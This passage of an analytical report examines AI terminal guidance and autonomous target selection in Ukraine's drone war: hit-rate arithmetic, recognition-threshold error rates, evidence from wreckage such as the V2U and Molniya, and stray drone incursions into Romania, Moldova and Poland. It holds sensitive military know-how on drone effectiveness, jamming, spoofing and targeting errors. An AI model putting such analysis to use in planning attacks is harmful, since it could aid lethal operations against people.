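Jajcay's records of his own team, which flew without guidance, allow a rough check on whether 70 to 80 per cent is possible. Of the team's sorties, 43 per cent succeeded, about 10 per cent reached the target but the warhead failed, and about 37 per cent were brought down by jamming and interference. If guidance had brought all the drones in that last group to their targets, and warheads had failed at the same rate, the success rate would have risen by 30 points to 73 per cent. That is within CSIS's range, but it assumes that no drone lost its link before the pilot could lock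 on. Guidance could add a little more by correcting pilots' misses, but it cannot fix dead batteries or the technical faults that, in Jajcay's experience, a quarter of drones had before take-off.

Results for particular systems suggest a smaller and less certain gain. In a front-line unit's first trials of the TFL-1, all ten drones hit. The Nemesis brigade then used it in combat, where roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded, according to a pilot there. With so few strikes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reportedly hits more than 70 per cent of the time. For FPV drones in general, Small Wars Journal (2026) found in May that Ukrainian sources still typically put the hit rate at 20 to 50 per cent, with large differences between units.

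Azhnyuk claims that his module makes strikes two to four times more effective, according to Litnarovych. That would raise a 15 per cent success rate to between 30 and 60 per cent. For a team like Jajcay's, with a rate of 43 per cent, only the low end of the claim is possible, since doubling the rate would bring it to 86 per cent and multiplying it by more than about 2.3 would take it past 100.

In September 2026, the Ukrainian ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, ran the test that comes closest to a standard one. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company needed two hits in at most three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

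If a company's drones hit with probability p, its chance of at least two hits in three attempts, and so of passing the test, is 3p² − 2p³. A hit rate of 75 per cent gives an 84 per cent chance of passing, so about six of seven companies should pass, and six did. If every company's true hit rate were 50 per cent, six or more would pass only about one time in 16. The trial therefore supports a high hit rate, but only under its own conditions. The published scenario mentions no jamming, smoke or decoys, and the trial had no comparison group of human pilots.

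### How many drones it takes to hit one target

A higher success rate reduces the number of drones an attacker needs. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 15 per cent success rate, an attacker needs 15 drones for at least a 90 per cent chance of a hit. At 75 per cent, two drones give a 94 per cent chance.

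The table applies the formula to four of the rates above. It uses Jajcay's figure of about $500 in materials per sortie and adds 10 per cent for drones with guidance, the added cost The Fourth Law quotes.

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Middle of CSIS's range without guidance | 15 | $7,500 |
| 43% | Jajcay's team, without guidance | 5 | $2,500 |
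| 50% | Nemesis brigade's first TFL-1 strikes | 4 | $2,200 |
| 75% | Middle of CSIS's range with guidance | 2 | $1,100 |

By CSIS's figures, guidance cuts the number of drones needed from 15 to two. By the rates from two particular units, Jajcay's team and the Nemesis brigade, it cuts the number from five to four. This comparison is weak too, because the units' figures come from different sectors and periods, but it shows how much the larger reduction depends on the low baseline rate in CSIS's figures.

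CSIS reports that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures appear to be averages, since an attacker with a 12 per cent success rate needs about eight attempts on average to hit a target, and with bad luck many more.

Drones with the same software often fail together, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that guidance works 90 per cent of the time on five days out of six and always fails on the sixth because of fog. The average is still 75 per cent, but two drones launched together have an 82.5 per cent chance of at least one hit, and adding more drones can't raise that above about 83 per cent. A new camouflage pattern could also make all the drones fail together, and the attacker might discover this only after launching.

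Outside Ukraine too, the number of drones needed per target determines how many targets a stockpile can threaten at once. With 3,000 drones, an army could attack 200 targets at 15 drones each or 1,500 at two each. This gain from terminal guidance applies to short-range drones whose main problem is jamming. Terminal guidance does little for long-range drones, which mostly have to survive air defences. According to Militarnyi's report on research by the British institute RUSI, Ukrainian officers said about ten drones typically get through when they send 100 to 150 against a well-defended Russian site.

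### Nobody can call off the strike

After a drone locks onto its target, a pilot who sees a mistake can take back control only while the link works. The AI Incident Database reproduces a New York Times account of a Bumblebee attack on a warehouse in Borysivka that Russian soldiers were using. The drone lost contact with its two operators during its descent, adjusted its heading and speed by itself, and exploded against an outer wall. The operators had chosen the building, and human-piloted drones had already missed it, so for them the system worked as intended. But if they had learned after losing contact that civilians were inside, they could not have stopped the drone.

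Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and a shell may be in the air for a minute, while a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. By this comparison, terminal guidance adds little new and may be safer than artillery, because the pilot looks at the target moments before committing to the attack.

The comparison weakens as the lock range grows. From 1 km, the drone flies alone for 36 seconds. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its system can operate autonomously for up to 3 km, which would take almost two minutes. Makers want longer ranges because locking on earlier avoids more of the jamming, but each extra kilometre adds 36 seconds in which a truck can stop beside a school or its crew can surrender.

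Few drones are beyond recall at any one time. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about five a minute. If every drone had locked on from 500 metres and then lost its link, an average of one or two would have been beyond recall at any moment. At 3 km the average would have been about eight, with more during a massed attack. If a government ordered its forces to stop, the drones already beyond recall would finish their attacks within two minutes, and operators could still call off the rest as long as the links worked.

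In a crisis, though, one of those drones may be enough to cause escalation if it hits a foreign official's car or a patrol from a state that is not yet at war. Losing the link also cuts off the video, so the operator may not know what the drone struck unless another drone was filming. A government that has to explain the strike within the hour might be able to show which object its operator marked, but not whether the drone hit that object or why nobody stopped it. Designers can make a drone break off its attack when it loses its link, but jamming would then defeat it again.

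## When software chooses the target

If a drone's link fails before anyone has marked a target, or the drone never had a link, software can choose one. Engineers call this automatic target recognition. The task is fairly easy for the Harpy, because a receiver can tell radar transmitters apart by their signals. A cheap drone has to recognize targets with a camera, which shows tractors, buses and fuel tankers as well as tanks.

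### How a score becomes an attack

Developers train a recogniser on thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the objects. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the labels are usually broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". The recogniser adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. In flight, it draws a box around each possible object in a video frame and scores the box for each category, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means the boxed part of the frame closely resembles the tanks in the training set.

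The drone attacks an object whose score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would attack an object that scores 0.85 but not one that scores 0.75. It then steers as it would if a pilot had marked the target. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed such scores to the reporter of Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Some Russian vehicles in the foreground of his pictures scored up to 90 per cent, and vehicles farther away scored less.

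Among objects that the software scores at 90 per cent, the share that are tanks also depends on how many tanks are in the area and how many other things look like them, so it need not be nine in ten. Suppose a drone searches an area with two tanks and 200 other objects of similar size, and its threshold lets it recognise 90 per cent of tanks while mistaking 1 per cent of the other objects for tanks. On average it will flag 1.8 tanks and two other objects, so if it attacks the first thing it flags, it will be wrong about half the time. With a stricter threshold, it might recognise 60 per cent of tanks and mistake only 0.1 per cent of the other objects for tanks. About one in seven flagged objects would then not be a tank, but the drone would miss 40 per cent of the tanks.

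If the tanks have driven away, every target the drone flags is false. A drone that searched the whole area would still have an 87 per cent chance of finding something to attack with the looser threshold, and an 18 per cent chance with the stricter one. The person who draws the search area, perhaps from yesterday's reconnaissance, can therefore affect the error rate as much as the software does. The same risk arises if spoofing sends the drone into a district that never had any tanks.

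### Why unfamiliar scenes cause errors

A recogniser learns whatever separates one category from another in its training pictures, including details its developers never noticed. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand in muddy fields, mud may raise the score for "tank". Snow can confuse a model trained on too little winter footage, Euromaidan Press reports. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told the same outlet that after Operation Spiderweb, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft. An aircraft that no longer resembles the training pictures gets a lower score.

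Those changes cause misses. Unfamiliar scenes can also cause attacks on the wrong object, because the program can only score objects against the categories it was trained on. If the training pictures included no combine harvesters, the program might give one a low score in every category or a high score for "armoured vehicle". Developers cannot tell which from its results on familiar pictures. They can add harvesters to the training set once they know about the problem, but labelling footage is slow and expensive, and vehicles at the front keep changing as crews add cages and netting.

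Distance makes recognition even harder. In the image from a camera that is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a tank 7 metres long spans about eight pixels at 500 metres and about 39 at 100 metres. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Sharper cameras and thermal cameras help, but they add to the cost of an aircraft that flies only once.

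The least favorable account of field results came from an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. By his account to Euromaidan Press, human pilots regularly spotted targets that drones with AI assistance missed during trials at the front, even though developers had trained the software on ample footage of Russian tanks. Hipp expects the next version of his model to match the best pilots, but he has a commercial interest in it. Both men were talking mainly about finding targets. A model that misses half the tanks wastes drones, but it may attack the wrong object either often or rarely.

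### What each kind of evidence can prove

Evidence that a drone chose its own target comes from wreckage, from intelligence services and officials, and from manufacturers. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera, a computer fast enough to run image-recognition software, and no radio, but only the code can show how the computer used the software's output. Intelligence services may have seen the code, but they rarely publish it, and Ukraine's service has reasons to emphasise the danger of Russian weapons. Manufacturers know their software best, but they profit from exaggerating what it can do.

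| Weapon | Physical evidence | Who says software chose the target | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian V2U | Nvidia computer and camera, with no operator link on variants from late 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | Probably dozens of flights a day in May 2025 |
| Russian Gerans with seekers | Camera-based guidance modules | Ukrainian intelligence, for some newer long-range weapons | No reliable count |
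| Russian Molniya with Nvidia computer | Recovered drones with readable code | Ukrainian officers and drone experts | Tests from May to July 2026 |
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Chasiv Yar | None published | One drone manufacturer | One test in about mid-2024 |
| Ukrainian drones in Crimea | None published | A former defence minister | Tests in 2026 |

The V2U is a small fixed-wing attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can process video on board, along with an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor and many Chinese parts. The agency concluded that the V2U navigates by stored terrain images, as some Ukrainian attack drones do. Early V2Us may have used the wireless adapter to exchange data with an operator or with each other.

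Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon in September 2026 that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications that would suggest operator control. Nobody could have approved a strike by such a drone after launch. Either the software picked an object to strike, or the drone flew to coordinates that a person had entered. The presence of a camera and a computer does not show which happened, because the drone needs both for navigation.

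The evidence that Gerans choose their own targets is weaker. Some carry a seeker, a sensor that guides a weapon to its target. McAuliffe says an operator selects the target on these Gerans before the onboard computer takes over, which makes this terminal guidance. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation into Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, describes a module called Susanin that navigates by camera on the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5. Susanin runs on a computer the size of a credit card, while the unit that does the same job on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg and has a processor from the 1980s. Susanin makes a Geran harder to jam but does not let it choose a target.

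Russia has also put Jetson computers in some long-range weapons. International Business Times mentions one in the MS001 drone, which Ukrainian air defences intercepted in the Sumy region. *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, reports another in the S-71M missile. Ukrainian intelligence judged only that this one might have been used for AI guidance. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN cite broader intelligence claims about drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets. They also argue that a drone whose software detects and classifies objects for an operator's approval needs no further hardware to attack without that approval. If so, the wreckage of a drone that required approval could be identical to that of one that did not.

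### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published in August. Ukrainian investigators told the Times that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software had then picked the exact aim point, probably propane tanks, which the drone missed.

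Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the investigators' reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia had cameras and Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data on one computer was not encrypted, so experts could open the stored terrain images and the code. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

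Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also fly a preset route with no radio, so missing antennas would prove little without the code. The code is far better evidence, but all the published findings about it come from Ukrainian experts. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other, unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in a photograph was its product. Their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. She said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind if the findings are confirmed.

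Even if every finding is correct, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to attack. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon was semi-autonomous if the target was the station and autonomous if the target was whichever tank the software selected. An operator flying a drone at the same tanks by video could also have missed and killed the same people, so the deaths are poor evidence that software picks worse targets than people do.

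The strike matters mainly because operators who can send a drone to look for propane tanks at one station can use the same program to search a whole district. Rzeczpospolita quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described the system as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Training on simulated scenes avoids the need to collect real pictures, but real streets differ from simulated ones in many small ways, any of which can change how the program scores an object.

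### Ukraine's own tests

The claim that Ukrainian drones have killed people without human control comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone maker Aero Center. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) traces it to a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, in which he described a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, cut their communications and used onboard AI to search for and attack targets. Kokhanovskyy called this "Terminator mode". The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

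Nobody appears to have watched the attack. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which draws on a report by Ars Technica, says that people later flew piloted drones over the area and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. The area is one of the most heavily shelled on the front, so the soldiers could have died earlier or from something else. Footage from before the test, or drone fragments beside the bodies, would make the inference much stronger.

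McAuliffe raises a different doubt in Salon, writing that the drones were reportedly pre-programmed and may not have selected their own targets. Whether they did depends on what the testers programmed. UNIAN reports that the drones were programmed to fly to the front and then attack any target they detected in a set area. That would count as autonomous target selection under the Pentagon's definition, whereas attacking a list of preset coordinates would not.

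Software may have chosen targets in combat as early as 2020. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, were among the weapons that hunted retreating fighters there the year before. The panel did not say clearly whether the Kargu-2s had killed anyone while operating without that link.

The more recent Ukrainian claim has better backing. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea over the previous months. According to his account in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Fedorov was in a position to know about his own side's weapon, but he also had reason to advertise Ukrainian technology. He did not say how many flights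 or mistakes there were. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require people to verify targets in the final stage, so the ministry either exempts tests or interprets the rule more loosely than its wording suggests.

### Swarms that do not talk to each other

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that exchange information and change their plans together. The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software for this. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used it in more than a hundred missions, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. The drones worked out among themselves which routes to take and when to drop the bombs, but a person had approved the attack. Swarmer had mainly automated the coordination of drones, which is a separate function from choosing targets.

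The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance systems, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry, that the term "swarm" is overused and often refers to basic coordination or visual identification. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 a Ukrainian radio expert saw six Russian drones with wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another. The group of six at Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so the drones could have coordinated only by sight or by following a plan set before launch.

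Radio silence protects such a group from jamming but keeps the drones from sharing what they find. If one drone identifies a vehicle as a school bus, it cannot send that information to the other five. Several drones may also attack the same object because they receive no signal that it has already been hit. A swarm that exchanges data avoids these problems but can be jammed, which is why The Fourth Law regards true swarming as still difficult in combat.

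The Fourth Law advertises more autonomy than it has delivered. The third of five steps in its public roadmap is "Autonomous Search and Destroy". The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that in 2025 it followed its terminal-guidance module with one that times bomb drops after an operator designates the target. It expects autonomy to carry out certain standard missions independently only in five to ten years, which is a cautious forecast for a company with an interest in optimism.

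### Had full autonomy arrived by late 2026?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. But the same paper cited reports of a Russian drone that detected, classified and selected targets and could strike them without an operator's approval. Its Jetson computer and terrain navigation match those of the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six.

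CSIS's judgment that autonomy had not reached the battlefield depended on its demanding definition of autonomy. The evidence from 2026 does not show any drone coping reliably with unpredictable surroundings. A Molniya drone that looks for propane tanks at a chosen petrol station is doing a much simpler task.

Developers and analysts interviewed by Euromaidan Press disagreed. Stepanenko said automatic decision-making was still missing. A drone developer for the National Guard who goes by Walrus said both sides already had it but did not use it widely, and he expected more of it within 18 months. The later V2Us, the code from Zaporizhzhia and Fedorov's statement support Walrus's account. By the Pentagon's definition, both armies have probably used autonomous drones in combat, at least in tests. Salon says that there are no reliable numbers for drones with any AI functions, but that they appear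 to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Drones that choose their own targets must be an even smaller share.

Russia has a strong reason to increase that share. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that without Starlink or a network of relays, it can strike deep behind the front only if it already knows the target's coordinates. A drone that finds trucks by itself would let Russia attack moving targets there without a network. They also argue that enough cheap drones would fully offset a 25 per cent error rate. That may be true for an attacker who counts destroyed trucks, but 1,000 drones would make about 250 errors. If even one in 25 of those errors were an attack on the wrong object, there would be ten such attacks.

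### One wrong target in a thousand

No army has published the rate at which its autonomous drones attack the wrong object, so any calculation has to assume one. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000 on each sortie, and that the sorties are independent. The chance of no error in n sorties is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

At an average of one error per 1,000 sorties, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 sorties is 63 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. After 3,000 sorties, the chance of at least one error is 95 per cent. If the V2U reports are right, Russia would have reached 1,000 sorties within three to five weeks in the spring of 2025.

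Better target-recognition software mostly delays the first error rather than preventing it. At one error in 10,000 sorties, an army has a 63 per cent chance of at least one error after 10,000 sorties. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so if one in 20 had chosen its own target, it would have flown that many sorties within a month.

Most wrong targets, such as a shed, a burnt-out truck or a wrecked tank, would cause no crisis. If one in ten were something that mattered to another government, such as an aid convoy or a foreign patrol, the chance of hitting at least one of these in 1,000 sorties would be about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for hitting any wrong target. Over 10,000 sorties, the chance of hitting at least one that mattered would rise to 63 per cent.

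When drones share software, their targeting errors cluster, just as their misses do. A model might, for example, make no mistakes on 49 days out of 50, but attack the wrong object on one sortie in 20 in the first snow of winter. Its average error rate would be one in 1,000. An army that launched 1,000 of these drones on one randomly chosen day would have a 98 per cent chance of no errors and a 2 per cent chance of about 50. Days with any error would be much rarer than if each drone erred independently, but the bad days would be far worse. A neighbouring state could accept one stray strike as a malfunction, but would find it hard to believe that 50 in an afternoon were accidental.

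### Human operators make mistakes too

Supporters of autonomy reply that people also attack the wrong targets. If human operators err once in 1,000 sorties, a thousand sorties carry the same 63 per cent chance of at least one error. People can make such mistakes even with ample time and good cameras. On 29 August 2021 American operators watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that its driver was helping the Islamic State group, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An FPV pilot with a flickering picture has only seconds to decide. If software made fewer mistakes than that pilot, using it would save lives.

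It is not known how well software chooses targets compared with human pilots. Developers claim that recognisers can outperform remote pilots, International Business Times reports, but the Ukrainian officer quoted earlier found that they missed things pilots saw. UNIAN notes that it is unclear how the quadcopters in the Ukrainian test compared with pilots at choosing targets. A fair trial would show the same scenes to pilots and to the software, include buses, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and count attacks on the wrong object separately from missed targets. The usual figure of 80 per cent accuracy does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

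Autonomy could increase the number of errors even if it lowers the error rate, because it also lets each operator make more attacks. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that a single operator could control strikes on several targets at once, which Ukraine wants because it is short of soldiers. If software halves the error rate and each operator launches four times as many drones, the number of wrong targets doubles. Copies of one program are also more likely than different pilots to make errors at the same time.

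Keeping an operator to approve each target helps only if the operator catches the software's mistakes. If the software proposes a wrong target once in 100 sorties and the operator rejects nine out of ten of these, the drone attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 sorties. If the operator rejects only half, the rate is once in 200. In a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study cited by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement. The faster the recommendations arrive, the less time the operator has to check each one. If the operator approves them all without checking, the drone attacks the wrong object once in 100 sorties, as it would with no operator.

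A mistake by software may also leave less evidence than a mistake by a pilot. A commander can question an FPV pilot and watch the recording. Small Wars Journal notes that drones with little or no data link may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes a strike harder to investigate and easier to deny. The attacking government would have the mission plan and a copy of the software, but it might not know what the camera showed. The country that was hit could know more if it recovered a drone whose computer still worked, as Ukraine did in Zaporizhzhia.

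## Stray and diverted drones in Romania, Moldova and Poland

Most of the drones that have come down in countries outside the war show no sign of having selected a target autonomously. They flew into Romania, Moldova, Poland or one of the Baltic states, and the government there had to work out why, often from wreckage. The cause can matter more than the damage, because a government will respond differently to a drone that strayed off course than to one sent deliberately.

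### How a drone ends up in the wrong country

A stray drone crosses a border because of a fault, damage or a navigation error, while a diverted drone crosses because jamming or spoofing pushed it off course. Crews deliberately route other drones across borders, either to save distance or on orders.

Spoofing can quickly send a drone many kilometres off course, while the error from jamming builds up during the flight. Fragments from an air-defence missile can bend a control surface or break an antenna, and the drone may then fly on in a straight line or a wide curve until its fuel runs out. Crews also mistype coordinates. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so a wrong digit in the first decimal place moves a waypoint at least 11 km north or south.

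Small heading errors become large misses over a long flight. A drone that flies straight but 5 degrees off its planned course misses by 8.7 km after 100 km (100 × sin 5°) and by 87 km after 1,000 km. *Russian Gerbera drones reach Poland due to additional fuel tanks* (Cherevko, 2025) gives the Gerbera's speed as around 160 km/h. At that speed, a gentle crosswind of 14 km/h can push a drone 5 degrees off course. An autopilot with a good satellite signal measures this drift and corrects it, but one without a signal may not.

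### Romania, from Plauru to Galați

The Ukrainian port of Izmail lies just across the Danube from the Romanian village of Plauru. In November 2025 a Russian drone set fire to a gas tanker there, 250 metres from the village, and the villagers had to leave, according to O Povo's *Drones russos voam livremente sobre Moldávia e Romênia* (2025). A drone with a heading error of 5 degrees is 250 metres off course in less than 3 km.

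The first Russian drone known to have crashed in Romania was an Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone, which fell 70 km inside the country in March 2022 after apparently losing contact with its operators. The next crashed in a field near Plauru in September 2023, and searchers later found debris from other drones in the area. Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?* (2026) attributes this debris to attacks on nearby targets in Ukraine.

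Crossings then became more frequent. Romania's defence ministry had counted 11 by mid-September 2025 (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). By the end of May 2026 it had counted 28, and drone fragments had been found 47 times, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site citing Reuters. If the ministry counted the same way both times, Romania had 17 crossings in those eight and a half months, compared with 11 in the previous three and a half years.

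On 25 November 2025 a drone flew a wide loop over eastern Romania, apparently staying in the country's airspace for hours, and came down in a tree on a farm in Puiești, 50 km from the Moldovan border. Four NATO fighters pursued it, but their pilots seem to have lost sight of it several times and hesitated to shoot. It apparently carried no explosives. O Povo argues that the route, from Crimea over the Black Sea to the Danube delta and then inland, suggests a deliberate order, while Romania's president called such episodes accidents. Jamming alone does not easily explain the loop, but a damaged control surface could have caused it.

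The most serious damage was in Galați, a city on the Danube near the Ukrainian and Moldovan borders. In late April 2026 a Russian drone hit a power pylon and damaged a building there. On 29 May, during another attack on Ukrainian infrastructure near the river, a Geran-2 drone crossed the border, and military radars tracked it to the south of the city. Romania Insider's *Ukraine war* reports that it struck the roof of a block of flats at about 2 a.m. and that its entire explosive charge detonated. The blast set a tenth-floor flat on fire and slightly injured a woman and a teenager. About 70 residents left the building. Romania had sent up two F-16s at 1:19 a.m. with permission to fire, but according to Defence24, the defenders lost contact with the drone as it approached the city.

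Officials gave no technical cause in their first statements. One plausible explanation is that the drone overshot its target. The Ukrainian port of Reni is about 20 km east of Galați. If Reni was the target, a Geran that came from the east and failed to dive would have reached Galați about seven minutes later. Romania's foreign ministry called the strike an irresponsible escalation and NATO's spokesperson condemned Russia's recklessness, but neither said that Russia had aimed at Galați.

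From July, Romanian and allied fighter jets shot down several drones, but others crashed before anyone fired at them. On 24 August a drone without a warhead came down near farm buildings after radar lost it. On 1 September a resident of Viișoara, about 30 km from the Moldovan border, found a damaged drone in a field. Intelligence service specialists found explosives in it and blew it up, according to Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, but its origin remained unclear. On 31 October two Gerberas without warheads flew in from Moldova, leading Romania to close three airports.

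### Moldova's repeated crossings

Moldova, a non-NATO country between Romania and Ukraine, recorded 84 air incidents between January and 21 November 2026. Frunze (2026), in *O nouă dronă cu propulsie reactivă a survolat spațiul aerian*, puts the total since 2022 at 121, so more than two-thirds happened in 2026. The count includes explosions on the ground and discoveries of fragments as well as flights.

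Several drones crossed the same corner of Moldova, the south-eastern district of Ștefan Vodă, which juts into Ukraine's Odesa region. They passed near the villages of Crocmaz and Căplani on 16 October and on 17, 20 and 28 November, according to Frunze, UNN's *A drone crashed and exploded in Moldova* (2026) and UA.News' *A Russian drone violated Moldova's airspace*. On at least three of those days, the drone left within about two minutes. Planned routes that cut this corner are a more likely explanation than random faults, which would scatter the crossings more widely. Russian planners may choose such routes because Ukrainian gunners cannot freely fire into Moldova. Heavy drone traffic around Odesa could also explain some of the clustering.

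Another flight in the same district also looks planned. On 21 November a jet-powered drone entered near the village of Purcari at 11:20, left at 11:25, and came back along the same line at 11:31 for another minute. A drone that had lost its position would be unlikely to retrace its path, so this one was probably following a programmed loop or an operator's commands.

The worst day of that month was 17 November, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. UNN's *Moldova reports a drone crash and explosions in three districts* (2026) says that a Geran-2 entered from the Odesa region at 15:49, left, and re-entered at 16:02. Moldova closed its entire airspace at 16:27, as a drone headed toward the capital, Chișinău. According to Libnanews' *Moldova* (2026), the defence ministry detected seven drones in less than two and a half hours and provisionally located five impacts on the ground. An airliner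 arriving from Egypt had to wait near the Romanian border for about 30 minutes. It was flying above 3,000 metres, while the drones flew no higher than 1,000.

Moldova can do little about drones that enter its airspace. O Povo reports that when six Russian drones entered on 25 November 2025, and one landed on the roof of a commercial building in Cuhureștii de Jos, the country had no working air defence against drones and could not shoot them down. In 2026 it mostly responded by tracking drones, closing its airspace and sending bomb-disposal teams. Because it cannot shoot at drones, Moldova does not risk hitting an airliner by mistake, but it also cannot control where a drone lands when it malfunctions or runs out of fuel.

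On 23 November 2026 an attack drone disappeared from radar near the Cuciurgan power station in Transnistria, a breakaway region where Russia keeps troops. *Dronă venită dinspre Odesa, detectată deasupra Republicii Moldova* (2026) reports that the separatist administration confirmed an explosion nearby but blamed a gas cylinder. If the administration had blamed a Ukrainian attack instead, Moscow would have had a pretext to act, and Moldova's radar track might not have refuted the claim.

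### The night of 9–10 September 2025 in Poland

Russia attacked Ukraine with several hundred drones that night. General Maciej Klisz, Poland's operational commander, later said that several hundred had been flying from Ukraine toward Poland, and that some had passed Kyiv and reached western Ukraine. The first drone crossed the Polish border at about 23:30 and the last at about 6:30.

Polish military prosecutors traced the flight paths to mobile launchers in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied Ukraine. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* reports that several drones flew over Belarus on the way. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, had said at the time that most came from Belarus. One drone reached Mniszków in central Poland, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and another reached Oleśno, near Elbląg in the north.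 At 160 km/h, a flight of 300 km takes almost two hours. Many of the drones fell because they ran out of fuel.

Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s flew to intercept the drones, supported by an Italian early-warning aircraft, a refuelling aircraft and German Patriot batteries, according to NATO. They shot down at least three drones. Poland closed four airports, including Warsaw's main one. Some missiles missed their targets and landed on a farm plot and in a wood. A NATO missile, rather than a drone, probably tore the roof off a house in Wyryki-Wola, but nobody was hurt.

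The drone count rose as searchers found more wrecks. Early reports counted 19, Tusk soon said 21, and Klisz gave 23 in November 2025. The Polish Ministry of National Defence told parliament that military police had secured debris at 24 locations in five provinces. When prosecutors closed the case in 2026, they listed more than 30 drones in 27 localities, three of which they kept secret.

Officials also gave different accounts of whether the drones carried explosives. Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025) reports that, the day after the incursion, prosecutors said at least three of the drones found in the Lublin region were Gerbera decoys, others were made of polystyrene, and none had explosives. Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025) reports that Klisz said two months later that even drones used as decoys had carried explosives. Both statements could be true,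 since the prosecutors' early communiqué, in wPolityce's *Nowy komunikat prokuratury o ataku dronów na Polskę* (2025), covers nine sites in one province, and Klisz may have been referring to drones found elsewhere. He may also have meant small charges that destroy a decoy's electronics.

Governments disagreed about whether the drone incursion into Poland was intentional. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the Kremlin wanted to test NATO's readiness. Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake, according to Reuters' *NATO to beef up defence of Europe's eastern flank* (2025). Russia denied having targets in Poland and claimed its drones could not fly that far. The Belarusian chief of staff blamed jamming by both sides, and said his forces had shot down some of the stray drones and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called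 the incursion reckless whether or not it was intentional.

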